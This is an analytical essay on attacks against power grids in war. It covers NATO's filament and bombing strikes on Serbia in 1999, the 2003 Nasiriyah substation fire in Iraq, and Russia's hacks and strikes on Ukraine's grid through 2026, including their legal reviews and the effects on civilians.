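NATO could cut the power but could not keep it off. Serbian repair crews restored it, and the second time they needed only four hours. Most people can put up with a four-hour power cut, even a repeated one. According to the magazine, NATO also hoped that the inconvenience would erode support for Milosevic, but Cole judges that it was "not particularly successful" in this.

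### High explosives in late May

In mid-May, NATO knocked out power in parts of Belgrade, Nis and Novi Sad, according to the Los Angeles Times' *War Wrap-Up*, which does not name the weapon. Much heavier attacks began about a week later. Hosmer's *The Conflict over Kosovo* (2001), another RAND study for the Air Force, reports that strikes on May 22 alone cut about 70% of Serbia's power. Lambeth describes three consecutive nights of attacks starting on May 24, which left 80% of Serbia without power. The earlier start date is probably right, because The Irish Times' *War Briefing* for the 61st day of the war already reported a third consecutive night of attacks.

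NATO was now dropping guided high-explosive bombs on the grid, and The Irish Times reported that it was using them together with filament bombs. After the first strike, a NATO general had admitted to a new type of bomb, though the Pentagon would not discuss it. By late May, NATO had stopped saying which weapons it was using against power stations, so the Serbs had to judge its intentions from the damage.

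Rade Filipovic, the Yugoslav industry minister, appealed to European energy officials on May 26, as reported in Tanjug's *Appeal of Minister Filipovic because of hard situation of energetic* (1999). He wrote that NATO's new conductive fibers had caused the first total breakdowns, which were brief. In the previous few days, however, he wrote that attacks had destroyed high-voltage lines, transformers and power stations, which would take a long time to repair even in normal circumstances. He warned that after more attacks like these, engineers would no longer be able to restart the system quickly.

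Filipovic wanted the bombing to stop, so he had reason to exaggerate, but American accounts also describe lasting damage. Cole says the bombs knocked out 70% of civilian electrical power "for weeks or months". Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Echoes From Allied Force* (1999) gives a preliminary official figure of 35% of electric power capacity destroyed. Lambeth warns that many early damage estimates were too high. Even if the 35% is accurate, it does not conflict with an outage affecting 70 or 80% of the country, because a working power station is little use to a city if bombs have destroyed the transformers and lines between them.

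Sources also disagree about the military effect of this second round. Haulman writes that the attacks on Belgrade's grid largely paralyzed what was left of the air defense network. But Lambeth reports that Serbian crews fired more than 30 missiles on May 27, the most on any night in nearly a month. The crews may have fired less accurately without the central network.

### Why NATO changed weapons

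According to Cole, the United States switched to destroying transformers because the Serbs had become so good at removing the fibers. Repair times fell from 15 hours to four in less than a week, which fits this explanation. If NATO wanted the blackouts to show that Serbia was at its mercy, crews with vacuum cleaners could weaken that message by restoring power within hours.

The alternative explanation is that NATO's aims had grown. Lambeth writes that after NATO's leaders agreed to expand the target list, the goals came to include punishing Serbia's political and military elites and weakening Milosevic's support at home. By late May, Clark acknowledged that NATO also wanted to disrupt the everyday life of Serbian citizens, although he still put the army in Kosovo first. Commanders had also received permission to attack civilian telephone and computer networks. Quick repairs to the grid cannot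 explain that decision, or why Short had wanted to bomb electrical targets long before anyone in Serbia had cleared fibers from the grid.

The two explanations are compatible, but the growth in aims was probably more important. When Chirac gave his consent, the outage was meant to last only a few hours, so quick repair became a problem only when people wanted a longer one.

The timing is harder to interpret. Two weeks passed between the second filament strike and the heavy bombing of the grid, although the crews had shown how fast they could work. Haulman notes that NATO sometimes took two weeks to approve a target. On May 7, an American bomber hit the Chinese embassy in Belgrade by mistake, and Clark then stopped attacks within five miles of the city center for almost two weeks. The five yards hit on May 2 were all outside that circle, but the outcry over the embassy may have made NATO more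 cautious about escalating anywhere.

It is also unclear how the Americans got past Chirac's opposition the second time. US officials later told RAND that most of the allies' concerns about attacking infrastructure had been resolved by the end of May, but that France remained an obstacle. The filament strikes, which Chirac had accepted as a substitute for bombing the grid, may have made the bombing easier to approve. Before May 2, the allies were arguing about whether to attack the grid at all. Once they had agreed to black out most of Serbia, they only had to decide how long the power should stay off.

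### Water and hospitals

The Los Angeles Times reported that even the first blackout threatened the lives of 70 premature babies, but did not say whether any died. A hospital's generator has to start within moments to keep incubators and ventilators running, so it made little difference to those babies whether the outage would last seven hours or several weeks.

The longer outages in late May also stopped water pumps. The Irish Times cited a Serbian news agency's report that water reserves had fallen to 8%, and said that only 40% of Belgrade had water. The Independent's *War in the Balkans* (1999) reported that Serbia's power company was pleading with customers to be patient. In his appeal, Filipovic listed hospitals, waterworks, bakeries, cold stores and city transport among the services that had lost power. Much of this information came from Serbian officials and media in wartime, and none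 of these reports includes a count of deaths caused by the outages.

The government seems to have been better supplied. Dragan Veselinov, the leader of an opposition party, called on it to come out of its bunker, "where they have both electricity and water", and propose new solutions for Kosovo. But Hosmer thinks the blackouts caused hardship for the families of many people connected to the regime.

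### The tribunal's review

During the war, Yugoslavia complained about the bombing to the United Nations war crimes tribunal in The Hague, which was already investigating crimes by Serbian forces. On May 14, 1999, before the heaviest attacks on the grid, the tribunal's prosecutor set up a committee to decide whether NATO's conduct called for an investigation.

The committee advised against an investigation. Anđelković-Lukić and Radović report that it found either the law was not clear enough or investigators were unlikely to obtain enough evidence to charge anyone. Yugoslavia's complaint had emphasized attacks on a passenger train, a refugee convoy, the state broadcaster, the Chinese embassy and a village in Kosovo, but not the attacks on the power grid.

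The committee said in its 2000 final report that opinions may differ about whether dual-use targets such as communications and transport systems count as military objectives. That left open the main legal question about the blackouts. The committee was only advising a prosecutor, so its conclusion was not an acquittal and set no precedent for or against cutting a country's power.

NATO's own statements would have made the case harder to judge, because Shea had given two reasons for cutting the power. Cutting power to headquarters and radars could meet the legal test of a definite military advantage, but reminding civilians that NATO can turn off their lights is much harder to justify that way.

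### Why Milosevic settled

On June 2, the Russian envoy Viktor Chernomyrdin and President Martti Ahtisaari of Finland brought NATO's terms to Belgrade. Milosevic accepted them by the next day, less than two weeks after NATO began bombing the substations. The two RAND studies give the blackouts a smaller part in his decision than the timing suggests.

Hosmer concludes that Milosevic settled mainly because he feared the bombing that would follow a refusal. This conclusion rests on Milosevic's explanation and on statements by his close associates and Yugoslav officials. They apparently believed that NATO, with Russia standing aside, was ready to demolish all of Serbia's infrastructure, including the remaining bridges, power facilities, telephone systems and factories. They had seen the attacks escalate and more aircraft arrive, and Chernomyrdin had predicted massive devastation if the war went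 on.

If Hosmer is right, Milosevic responded to harm that had not happened yet, much as Schelling's theory would predict. The filaments had helped by leaving the grid standing, so NATO could still threaten to destroy it, but they did little to make that threat believable. The bombing in late May did far more, because it showed that NATO was now willing to do damage that would take a long time to repair.

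Hosmer also thinks the bombing made it politically safe for Milosevic to concede. Serbs had rallied around him at first. Clark called the bombing "the only air campaign in history in which lovers strolled down riverbanks" at dusk and watched the fireworks. By mid-May, the mayors of two Serbian towns were calling for a quick end to the war, and some of Milosevic's inner circle had begun to lobby for one through his wife. When he gave in, there were no demonstrations against the settlement.

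The power cuts probably added to this pressure, but they did not start it. Hosmer writes that the public mood began to change after about a month of bombing, before the first blackout. According to Lambeth, attacks on factories, bridges and other infrastructure had halved Yugoslavia's economic output and put more than 100,000 people out of work by about the midpoint of the war. Some of the factories belonged to Milosevic's associates, who had their own reasons to want the bombing to stop. Only 19 of the 421 fixed targets NATO attacked were electrical.

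Soon after the war, some analysts argued that the air campaign had been ineffective and that Milosevic gave in because he feared a ground invasion. There was evidence that an invasion was becoming more likely. An American official had told Chernomyrdin that President Clinton was seriously considering one. On May 27, five NATO defense ministers met secretly to discuss what an invasion would take, and Britain had begun calling up reservists and booking ferries.

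Lambeth replies that NATO would have needed months to prepare an invasion, while the bombs were falling every day. This is a good answer to the claim that bombing achieved nothing, but a weaker one to the more modest claim that the prospect of an invasion helped, since a leader who expects to lose in the fall has a reason to settle in June. Hosmer's own account also suggests that the threat worked indirectly. He thinks the Russian president, Boris Yeltsin, abandoned Milosevic partly because Moscow expected an invasion.

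Both studies call for caution because the US Air Force paid for them and had an interest in learning that air power had won the war. Hosmer's best evidence, Milosevic's account, is also self-serving. A defeated leader looks better if he says he saved his people from annihilation than if he admits he misjudged NATO and lost Russia's support. The tribunal's late-May indictment of Milosevic for war crimes may also have affected his decision in ways he would not have wanted to discuss.

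The terms made it easier for Milosevic to give in. They recognized Yugoslavia's continued sovereignty over Kosovo and put the peacekeepers under United Nations authority. Hosmer believes this gave him some political cover, and Milosevic proclaimed the outcome a victory. He could accept NATO's demands and remain president, an option that some American planners had never meant to give Saddam.

The filament strikes alone probably did little to change his mind. He held out for a month after the first one, and his engineers repaired most of the damage within a day. The blackouts of late May probably mattered more, but those were caused by bombs that destroyed equipment, and NATO was also attacking much else that Serbia depended on.

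## Nasiriyah, 2003: a filament strike that left a city dark for a month

In 1999, Serbian crews cleared NATO's filaments within hours. When the United States used filaments in its 2003 invasion of Iraq, one strike started a fire that destroyed three transformers at a substation serving Nasiriyah, a southern city of about 560,000 people. Power did not fully return to the city for thirty days.

This thirty-day outage happened in 2003, though some accounts wrongly place it in the 1991 Gulf War. The two wars are easy to confuse because American Tomahawk missiles dropped filaments on Iraq's grid in both. In 1991, however, the manager of Nasiriyah's power plant shut it down himself.

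### Why the Americans spared the power plants

In 2003 the United States meant to overthrow Saddam Hussein, so its war aims were not limited. It still had a reason to leave the grid standing, though a different one from Schelling's, because it expected to be responsible for Iraq afterward. Major Michael Norton, an F-16 pilot quoted in *Air war strategies preserve Iraqi infrastructure, lives* (Gilmore, 2006), said planners knew that anything they destroyed from the air, including power stations, would need rebuilding after the war.

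The planners also doubted that a national blackout would help them win. Writing days before the invasion, Knights (2003) explained in *Infrastructure Targeting and Postwar Iraq* that ground troops would move almost as soon as the bombing began, so attacks on industry would take effect too slowly to matter. Planners had also come to think that losing the national grid disrupted civilians more than the army. The Pentagon now assumed that any strike on a dual-use target would harm civilians or their property, and required special authorization for such strikes. Knights expected the few attacks on electricity to focus on the supply to particular government and military sites.

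A senior official at US Central Command (CENTCOM), the headquarters running the war, told Human Rights Watch that American forces attacked distribution facilities throughout Iraq, mostly with filaments, but did not attack any power stations.

On April 4 a reporter asked about people in Baghdad who had no power, and Pentagon spokeswoman Victoria Clarke replied, "We did not have the power grid as a target," according to CNN's *Pentagon Briefing With Clarke, McChrystal* (2003). If she meant all of Iraq, the CENTCOM official's account contradicts her; the Nasiriyah strike had taken place 13 days earlier. She may have meant only Baghdad, which had kept its power until the previous evening. *Water Under Siege in Iraq* (2003), a report by the Center for Economic and Social Rights, which opposed the invasion, attributes Baghdad's blackout to damage at the Dawrah power plant during the battle for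 the nearby airport.

### Two attacks in two days

Much of what outsiders know about the Nasiriyah strike comes from *Off Target*, a report Human Rights Watch published in 2003. The organization sent three researchers to Iraq from late April to early June that year, and in early May they interviewed the city's engineers and the director of its main hospital.

At six in the morning on March 22, three Tomahawks scattered filaments over a 400-kilovolt substation that linked Nasiriyah's power plant to the city. A short circuit started a fire that destroyed three transformers and seems to have melted the station's wiring. The researchers learned that the owners would have to replace the transformers and rewire the whole site. The weapon was designed to disable equipment reversibly, but it failed to do so at this station.

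The city then depended entirely on another substation, North Electrical Station 132. An engineer who was there told the researchers that an American aircraft strafed it at ten the next morning. The attack destroyed three more transformers, some gas pipes and the air conditioning. Equipment that the gunfire had missed then overheated. The researchers saw large holes in the walls that looked like they came from aircraft cannon.

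The thirty-day figure, which came from the city's chief of electrical operations, therefore reflects both attacks. A photo caption in *Off Target* oversimplifies by blaming the filament fire alone. If the northern station had survived, it might have supplied part of the city while crews repaired the first station. But even without the strafing, crews would have had to do more than remove fibers to fix the first station.

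Nasiriyah had some electricity for at least part of the month. A coalition assessment on March 29 found "a limited amount of electricity and water", according to a cable from USAID (2003), the American foreign aid agency. A second USAID cable, from April 2, described the electricity as "only sporadic". *Off Target* says that power took a month to be "fully restored", which fits an unreliable supply better than a total blackout.

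Most residents probably waited several weeks for reliable power. On April 16, the Center of Excellence in Disaster Management & Humanitarian Assistance's *Iraq Humanitarian Assistance Report* (2003) still listed four of the city's water plants as partly working but without a power supply. Three days later, UNICEF found that power was limited and the water plants were running on generators six hours a day, according to ReliefWeb's *Water and sanitation in Iraq*.

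### Why the breakers did not save the transformers

A protective trip should have disconnected the station before heat could ruin it. Human Rights Watch does not explain why the station was damaged anyway, and describes no inspection of the relays or breakers. They may have been broken or too slow, or they may have worked properly, since even a brief arc can start a fire and large transformers usually contain flammable oil. Someone may also have restored the current while fibers were still on the equipment.

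The state of Iraq's grid makes worn-out protection a plausible explanation. Before the 2003 war Iraq could generate about 4,400 megawatts, less than half its capacity before the Gulf War. When reporters asked why restoring power was taking so long, USAID's head, Andrew Natsios, blamed the equipment. He said he had "never seen anything in such horrendous condition," that it was "rotting out," and that he was amazed it had worked at all (Shelby 2003, *Iraq's Power Generation Approaches Pre-War Level*). By October 2003, six months after Baghdad fell, capacity was back to only about 90% of its prewar level, although the Americans had not bombed the generating plants.

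Natsios was speaking about power equipment in general, so his remarks do not prove that the relays at Nasiriyah were faulty. But Iraq had rebuilt its grid in a hurry after the bombing of 1991 and then run it under sanctions for twelve years. If neglect did turn a short circuit into a fire, the bombing and the sanctions are probably partly to blame.

It is also unclear how the city got its power back in only thirty days. Manufacturers can rarely build and deliver a large transformer that fast, so crews must have found spares, moved transformers from elsewhere or routed power around the damage. They had to do this in a city where American marines and Iraqi forces fought for several days from March 23, according to Human Rights Watch. Looters then took spare parts and tools from the water plants, and may have robbed the electrical stations too. The same transformer damage might have caused a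 much shorter outage in a peaceful city with plenty of spare parts.

The regional supply was still unreliable after the repair. In May, officials in Samawah, which drew its electricity from Nasiriyah, told American aid workers that the supply was sporadic, according to Scoop's *Dart Assessment of Samawah*. The cause could have been the March attacks, the age of the equipment or looting.

### Wounded patients and dirty water

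The outage began a day before the worst fighting in the city. Nasiriyah's general hospital recorded 405 civilian deaths between March 20 and April 25, more than half of them in the nine days from March 23, according to Human Rights Watch's *Civilian Deaths in al-Nasiriyya*. Small-arms fire caused most of the city's civilian casualties.

The hospital's director, Ali Abd al-Sayyid, told the researchers that the loss of power was a huge impediment to treating the wounded. The generators ran at their limit, and the staff cut some less urgent services to provide basic treatment. He said nobody died as a direct result of the power loss.

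A hospital director is well placed to know whether a ventilator or an operating light failed, so his statement deserves weight, but it does not cover people who died at home or caught an infection from bad water. Finding such deaths requires a statistical comparison like the one for Spain's 2025 blackout, and nobody could have made one in Nasiriyah during a battle.

Abd al-Sayyid also said the outage caused a water crisis. Large treatment plants in Iraq's cities had their own power lines and standby generators, but fuel was scarce, and river water in Nasiriyah's province had to be desalinated as well as disinfected before people could drink it. The researchers saw many places where residents had dug up water and sewage pipes outside their homes to look for drinking water. The water they found was often contaminated, and the director reported diarrheal infections. By mid-April, UNICEF was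 reporting a large increase in diarrhea among the city's children under five, though the *Iraq Humanitarian Assistance Report* gives no numbers.

The power cut was one of several causes. Iraq's water system had deteriorated badly since 1990, and UNICEF knew of three cholera cases in Nasiriyah in February 2003, before the invasion. Insecurity delayed water deliveries in April, and looting made repairs harder. Still, the treatment plants ran for only six hours a day, too little to supply the city properly, and they could have run longer with reliable power.

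The American government had reason to expect this. In February 2003, USAID invited contractors to bid on repairing Iraq's urban water systems after the war. The invitation, as quoted by the Center for Economic and Social Rights, described every system as working at "a highly degraded level" and warned that power disruptions would severely compromise the piped supply. Even a brief outage that burned no transformers could therefore have disrupted the water supply.

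### An unexplained target

American officials gave no military purpose for the two attacks. Human Rights Watch asked two senior CENTCOM officials about them, and both declined to comment. The organization wrote that it could not see how the substations contributed to Iraqi military action or how attacking them helped ground operations in the city, and it called on the United States to explain the attacks fully.

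Marines met Iraqi forces on the outskirts of Nasiriyah just before dawn on March 23, less than a day after the filament strike, so the Americans may have wanted the defenders to be without power when the marines arrived. One of the CENTCOM officials gave a similar reason for bombing telephone exchanges, saying that Iraqi troops would be less likely to fight to the death if they had no orders from above and did not feel supervised. But he did not apply this to electricity, and the defenders fought hard anyway.

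The strafing is harder to explain. If the planners chose filaments so that the city could get its power back quickly, attacking its other substation with cannon the next day defeated that purpose. The strafing may not have been part of the same plan. A pilot supporting the marines might have fired on something near the substation, or might not have known why others had used filaments. In 1991, too, aircraft bombed plants that the filaments had left mostly intact.

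The Pentagon's general statements about its care for civilians do not show that the substations were lawful targets. But Human Rights Watch's *Summary and Recommendations* notes that *Off Target* does not assess the military advantage of any particular attack. Human Rights Watch seriously doubted that the Nasiriyah strikes were justified, but it did not find them illegal.

The organization also gave the Americans some credit for attacking distribution rather than the power plant, which would have taken much longer to rebuild. The filaments may also have spared people at the substation and made repairs quicker. Quicker repair is doubtful for a station that needed new transformers and wiring, but thirty days is still much shorter than the year that American analysts had allowed for repairing a transformer yard bombed in 1991.

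Human Rights Watch recommended that armed forces never attack generating plants, and attack distribution facilities only in ways that disable them temporarily. The United States had chosen a weapon that fits this advice for the 400-kilovolt station, but an attacker who follows the recommendation in good faith can still burn the transformers.

### Reversibility as a probability

The contrast with Serbia shows that the weapon alone does not determine whether an outage will be short, so an attacker can only estimate how likely the outage is to be reversible.

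Nobody can calculate that probability from the public record. The CENTCOM official did not say how many filament strikes there were in 2003. The researchers concentrated on areas with reported civilian deaths, so they could have missed both clean outages and other fires.

Even a low risk of fire can greatly increase the expected harm from a strike, so a planner who describes only the typical result can badly understate that harm. Suppose, for illustration, that nine strikes in ten cause a ten-hour outage and the tenth starts a fire that causes a thirty-day one. The average outage would then last 81 hours, even though most last ten. If an attacker hits five substations and each independently has a one-in-ten chance of burning, the chance that at least one burns is about 41%.

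In a real country the risks would be correlated, because the same power company usually maintains all the substations and they share a stock of spares. All five stations may survive if the company has kept its relays in good order, but several may burn at once if it has neglected them for years. Crews may then use the last spare transformer on the first station to burn, and the others may have to wait for repairs.

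An attacker can see a substation from above, but it is much harder to learn whether its relays work, when its breakers were last tested, or what spare parts are in the warehouse. The American view that commanders may disregard temporary disruptions assumes they can tell in advance which ones will be temporary. After Nasiriyah, a commander planning such a strike should at least weigh the chance of a long outage, especially if the grid is in poor repair.

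Such grids are common among the likely targets. Governments often impose sanctions on a country before they consider bombing it, and sanctions can make relays, breakers and transformers harder to buy. Serbia's equipment generally survived the filaments even though the country had been under United Nations sanctions for part of the 1990s. Still, years of economic pressure can leave a country less able to recover from a power cut that its attacker intends to be brief.

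## Ukraine, 2015–2026: from hacked substations to destroyed power plants

When the United States used filaments against the grids of Iraq and Serbia, it was trying to spare the equipment. Russia has used both temporary disruption and physical destruction against Ukraine's grid. Its hackers caused blackouts in 2015 and 2016 that Ukrainian engineers reversed within hours. Since October 2022, its missiles and drones have wrecked substations and power plants, and in early December 2026 most regions of Ukraine had scheduled outages every day.

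### Two hacked blackouts

On December 23, 2015, hackers took control of systems at three regional power companies and cut off about 225,000 customers, according to *The War on the Grid* (Global Rift, 2026). They opened circuit breakers remotely and disabled some of the computers the companies needed to close them again. Workers drove to the substations and closed the breakers by hand, restoring power after one to six hours. A year later, an attack on a transmission substation blacked out part of Kyiv for a little over an hour.

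In October 2020 the U.S. Department of Justice charged six officers of the GRU, Russia's military intelligence agency, over these attacks. Global Rift calls them the first known cases of hackers deliberately switching off a national power grid, though each blackout covered only a small part of the country.

The companies had to rebuild computers that the hackers had wiped, but no transformers burned. The 2016 blackout was one of the shortest in the history of these attacks, but the hackers may have tried and failed to destroy equipment. Joe Slowik, an analyst at the security firm Dragos, argued in 2019 that they had also tried to disable protective relays, so that a fault could damage the equipment once engineers turned the power back on.

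Russia admitted to neither attack and made no demands with them, so Ukraine had nothing to comply with.

### Substations, power plants and gas

Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022 and began bombing the grid systematically on October 10 of that year. In the first winter, it aimed mainly at the high-voltage substations that connect the national grid, though it also hit thermal and hydroelectric plants.

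In 2024 Russia turned to the power plants themselves. Between March 22 and August 31, the UN Human Rights Monitoring Mission in Ukraine recorded nine waves of coordinated attacks, which hit energy facilities in 20 of the 24 regions under government control. The mission reported that about 9 gigawatts of generating capacity had been destroyed, roughly half of what Ukraine needs in winter. By June, 73% of the country's thermal generating units were out of operation.

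The shift from substations to generating units made the shortage harder to relieve. Operators can sometimes route power around a burned substation, but losing a generating unit reduces the total supply, however good the remaining lines are. In the summer of 2024, some cities had blackouts of 12 hours or more a day, even without demand for heating.

Russia also made gas a major target. In October 2025, its missiles and drones heavily damaged the gas fields in the Kharkiv and Poltava regions, where Ukraine produces most of its own gas. Attacks on gas also strain the grid, because people who lose their heating turn to electric heaters. That winter, temperatures fell to minus 21°C, and millions of people had long outages of heating, electricity, water and gas, according to *Russian authorities committed crimes against humanity through attacks on Ukraine’s energy infrastructure* (United Nations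 in Ukraine, 2026).

Substations were again a main target in the fall of 2026. ABC News' *Russian attacks on Ukraine's energy grid intensify ahead of winter* (2026) reports that Ukraine's energy ministry counted more than 1,000 strikes on the energy sector between September and late November, many of them on substations that route power across several regions. After attacks on the night of October 13, President Volodymyr Zelensky said that 26 energy sites had suffered significant damage and at least 600,000 people had no power. On November 8, attacks on the Dnipropetrovsk region alone cut off another 600,000, according to RFE/RL's *Russian Strikes On Energy Targets Leave 600,000 Ukrainians Without Electricity*.

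The number of hours Ukrainians now go without power differs by region and changes with each attack. ABC News interviewed a woman whose elderly mother in Kyiv was getting electricity for only a few hours a day. *Fix it, get hit again* (Vivdych, 2026) reports that the grid operator had extended round-the-clock outage schedules to most regions by December 4.

### Why the power stays off

Explosives ruin the equipment that takes longest to replace, including large transformers, boilers and turbines. Ukraine's government has been building protective structures around the most important sites in and near Kyiv, but these cannot stop every missile.

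Damage to power plants does more harm in winter. On February 2 and 3, 2026, Russian strikes destroyed Kyiv's Darnytska plant, which generates electricity and heats more than 1,100 apartment buildings. ACLED, an organization that tracks political violence, judged in its *Ukraine war situation update* (2026) that repairs were unlikely within two months, by which time the heating season would probably be over. Even if engineers could eventually rebuild the plant, it would probably not heat those buildings again that season.

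Russia also strikes sites that Ukraine has just repaired, and sometimes the people repairing them. Vivdych quotes the energy minister, Denys Shmyhal, as saying that Russia targets repair crews. On December 2, 2026, an attack in Kyiv killed three energy workers, according to h.ua's *Російські атаки пошкодили енергетику в шести областях* (2026), a Ukrainian news report. Ten more were injured in Kyiv, Poltava and Chernihiv, some of them when a strike hit their vehicle. The report does not make clear whether the three who died were doing repairs, but it says repeat strikes and air-raid alarms were slowing crews down. In Serbia, workers with vacuum cleaners restored power within hours because they were not attacked while they worked.

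Ukrainian crews still restore power quickly. They reconnected almost 15 million customers in November 2026, according to h.ua's *Росія за три дні зими завдала понад 40 ударів по енергетиці України* (2026). That figure probably includes many households more than once, since crews reconnect the same neighborhoods after each attack. Russia carried out more than 40 further strikes on the energy system in the first three days of December.

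Under these conditions, restoration time is no longer a very useful measure, since the blackout has no clear beginning or end. In Ukraine, power comes back for part of the day, and the operator then cuts it again because there isn't enough for everyone. On December 3, operators in the Kharkiv region also had to make emergency cuts because damaged equipment had caused the voltage to drop.

Attacks on substations carry an additional danger in Ukraine, which gets much of its electricity from nuclear plants. A reactor needs outside power to keep it cool even when it is shut down, so a blackout could lead to a nuclear accident, causing damage that repairing the grid would not undo. The International Atomic Energy Agency has repeatedly sent experts to inspect the substations that supply this power.

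### What Russia says it wants

Russia has consistently said it strikes only military targets or targets that serve the Ukrainian armed forces. Some of its strikes fit that description. ACLED notes that Russian forces have commonly attacked energy and railway sites near the front to disrupt army logistics, which is a form of denial. Targeting the Darnytska plant is much harder to explain this way.

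Russian officials also describe the campaign as retaliation. On August 30, 2026, the Defense Ministry said it was preparing "massive strikes" on Ukraine's energy sector in response to attacks on Russia's civilian infrastructure and energy industry (Hürriyet Daily News, *Russia says preparing ‘massive strikes’ on Ukraine’s energy sector*). A few days earlier, Kremlin spokesman Dmitry Peskov had promised a "tough response" to Ukrainian strikes (Meduza, *Russia’s Defense Ministry says it is preparing large-scale strikes*, 2026).

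Retaliation may explain the timing of particular attacks, but it does not explain the whole campaign well. Russia began bombing the grid in 2022, well before Ukraine could seriously damage Russian refineries. President Vladimir Putin cited an explosion on the bridge to Crimea as the reason at the time. The Institute for the Study of War (ISW), an American think tank, reported in November 2026 that intercepted Russian plans called for systematic attacks on power generation and transmission.

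Other statements come closer to open coercion. In November 2022, Peskov said that Ukraine's leaders could end their people's suffering by meeting Russia's demands. The Pentagon had told the Serbs much the same in 1999, though about far shorter outages. In September 2026, Peskov called the protection of Ukraine's energy system a weak point for Kyiv, according to 24 Канал's *Ахіллесова п'ята України* (2026). Sources familiar with the Kremlin's thinking told the Financial Times that Putin did not want an energy deal before winter because he believed that strikes in the cold could force Kyiv into concessions. This account, which Meduza relayed in *Trump again says Russia and Ukraine agreed to an energy ceasefire* (2026), is anonymous but consistent with what Russia did next.

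### What the UN investigators found

The UN Human Rights Council set up an independent commission in 2022 to investigate violations in the war. In March 2023, the commission said the attacks on the grid might amount to crimes against humanity. In October 2026, after examining four winters of attacks, it concluded that Russian authorities had committed war crimes by intentionally attacking civilian objects, and crimes against humanity by following a state policy of depriving civilians of electricity and causing suffering.

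The commission relied on the accounts of 255 people who had lived through the previous winter in nine regions, and on doctors, aid groups and Ukrainian officials. Many of them described harm that a count of damaged substations would not include. Older people could not go to a shelter during air raids because they were afraid of getting stuck in an elevator, so they stayed in unheated apartments, sometimes without the devices they needed to stay alive. A man in Kyiv tried to stay awake all night because he feared dying of cold in his sleep.

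Ukrainian coverage of the findings also emphasizes deaths from cold, frostbite and hypothermia. A total for such deaths would be hard to produce because researchers would have to separate them from deaths caused by bombing, illness and the other strains of war. The comparison used for Spain's 2025 blackout also requires a normal week as a baseline, which Ukraine has not had since 2022. The monitoring mission counted at least 18 civilians killed and 84 injured in the spring and summer of 2024, but this count covers only people near the strikes.

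Russia had argued that the sites served both military and civilian users. The commission rejected this, citing the wide spread of the attacks, their effects over time and the fact that some of the sites had a civilian use, according to *Russia 'committed war crimes' making civilians suffer in Ukraine, UN inquiry says* (deHahn, 2026). The last reason is weak by itself, since every dual-use target has a civilian use. Stronger evidence comes from the commission's finding that commanders knew the heating plants they were attacking in large cities were indispensable in winter.

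The UN commission also cited an August 2026 statement by the Russian Defense Ministry that included the words "in winter you will freeze", according to h.ua's *Комісія ООН назвала удари Росії по енергетиці України воєнними злочинами* (2026). The Russian state broadcaster RT probably covered the same statement in *Минобороны России пообещало украинским военным «заморозку» предстоящей зимой* (2026), which presented it as a threat to Ukrainian soldiers. But few soldiers live in the apartment blocks that a city heating plant serves.

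Russia's UN mission replied that it does not recognize the commission's mandate and that the findings are based on "falsified data", according to ABC News' *Russia committed war crimes in Ukraine by attacking energy grid* (2026). The commission's chair, Erik Møse, said Russia had never responded to its requests for comment. The commission therefore had to infer intent largely from the pattern of attacks and from public statements.

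### Arrest warrants for four commanders

The International Criminal Court, which unlike the commission can put people on trial, had already issued four arrest warrants for the first winter's attacks on power plants and substations, from October 10, 2022, to March 9, 2023. The first two, issued on March 5, 2024, were for Sergei Kobylash, the commander of Russia's long-range bombers, and Viktor Sokolov, who had commanded the Black Sea Fleet. On June 25, the court added Sergei Shoigu, the defense minister during that winter, and Valery Gerasimov, the chief of the General Staff.

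The judges approved two war-crime charges, directing attacks at civilian objects and causing excessive incidental harm to civilians, and a charge of inhumane acts as a crime against humanity. The charge of excessive harm could still apply if a substation served the army, so showing that it did would not be enough to defeat that charge.

A warrant means that judges found reasonable grounds to believe the charges, a much lower standard than conviction requires. Russia does not accept the court's authority and is unlikely to hand anyone over. Even so, the warrants went much further than the 2000 review of NATO's bombing, which recommended against opening an investigation. The UN commission later named Putin among those responsible for planning the energy attacks, but the court's 2023 warrant for him concerns the deportation of Ukrainian children.

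### Energy truces, real and announced

The two sides have tried several times to exempt energy from the war. In March 2025, they agreed to a 30-day moratorium brokered by the United States, but it "did not last", according to FDD (2026), an American think tank.

The next attempt came during the severe cold of January 2026. President Trump said on January 29 that he had personally asked Putin not to fire on Kyiv and other cities for a week, and that Putin had agreed. The Kremlin said Putin had agreed to spare only Kyiv, and only until February 1. Zelensky said the pause had started the night after Trump's announcement. According to Polskie Radio (2026), Trump later said it had run "Sunday to Sunday" and that Putin had kept his word. The news agency RBC-Ukraine said it was unclear when the truce had started, how long it was meant to last, or whether any formal agreement existed.

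However, ACLED's data show that Russian forces did pause their targeted strikes on power plants, substations and gas infrastructure from January 30 to February 1. Ukraine still reported strikes on energy facilities and railways near the front, and Russia kept sending drones. Russia then launched 450 drones and 71 missiles in one attack, according to OSW (2026), a Polish research center, and destroyed the Darnytska plant. RBC-Ukraine suggested that the weather had played a part, since forecasters expected the frost to ease from February 4.

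Russia gave up very little by pausing so briefly. The pause pleased Trump during peace talks, and on Monday Russia still had any missiles it would have fired that weekend. Ukraine could reconnect some customers in a few days but could not replace a transformer.

Trump announced two more truces in the fall of 2026, but neither seems to have existed. On September 14, he said that each side had agreed not to hit the other's energy targets. On October 11, he declared an energy ceasefire "effective immediately". Zelensky told Axios that he had not known of it but that Ukraine would accept it. A senior Ukrainian official said repair teams were then restoring electricity and water in Kyiv. Within a day, Russia had struck a power plant and other energy facilities, according to CBS News' *Ukraine's Zelenskyy says it's "increasingly evident that Russia is unwilling to accept* (2026).

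Russia's foreign minister, Sergey Lavrov, said on October 12 that Zelensky had "not earned a respite on the battlefield". A prominent Russian military blogger said a truce would deprive Moscow of its main leverage, because strikes on airfields and factories put much less pressure on Ukraine than wearing down its grid. Both statements appear in NV's *Kremlin rejects energy truce and 60-day election pause* (2026). By late October, Peskov was saying that Moscow wanted peace and not a truce, according to RT's *Песков* (2026). In late November, the Kremlin dismissed a European call for a winter-long truce.

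The truces had no written terms, no agreed start and no one to monitor them. The larger problem was that Russia expected to gain more from attacking the grid in winter than from sparing it. Better drafting would not have changed that, though it might have prolonged the January pause by a few days.

### Ukraine's strikes on Russian energy

Ukraine has also attacked energy targets in Russia, mainly oil refineries. Zelensky said in November 2026 that Ukrainian strikes had disabled more than half of Russia's refining capacity, though he had a strong incentive to give a high figure. Refineries supply fuel to an army, so strikes on them are usually easier to justify on military grounds than strikes on a city's heating.

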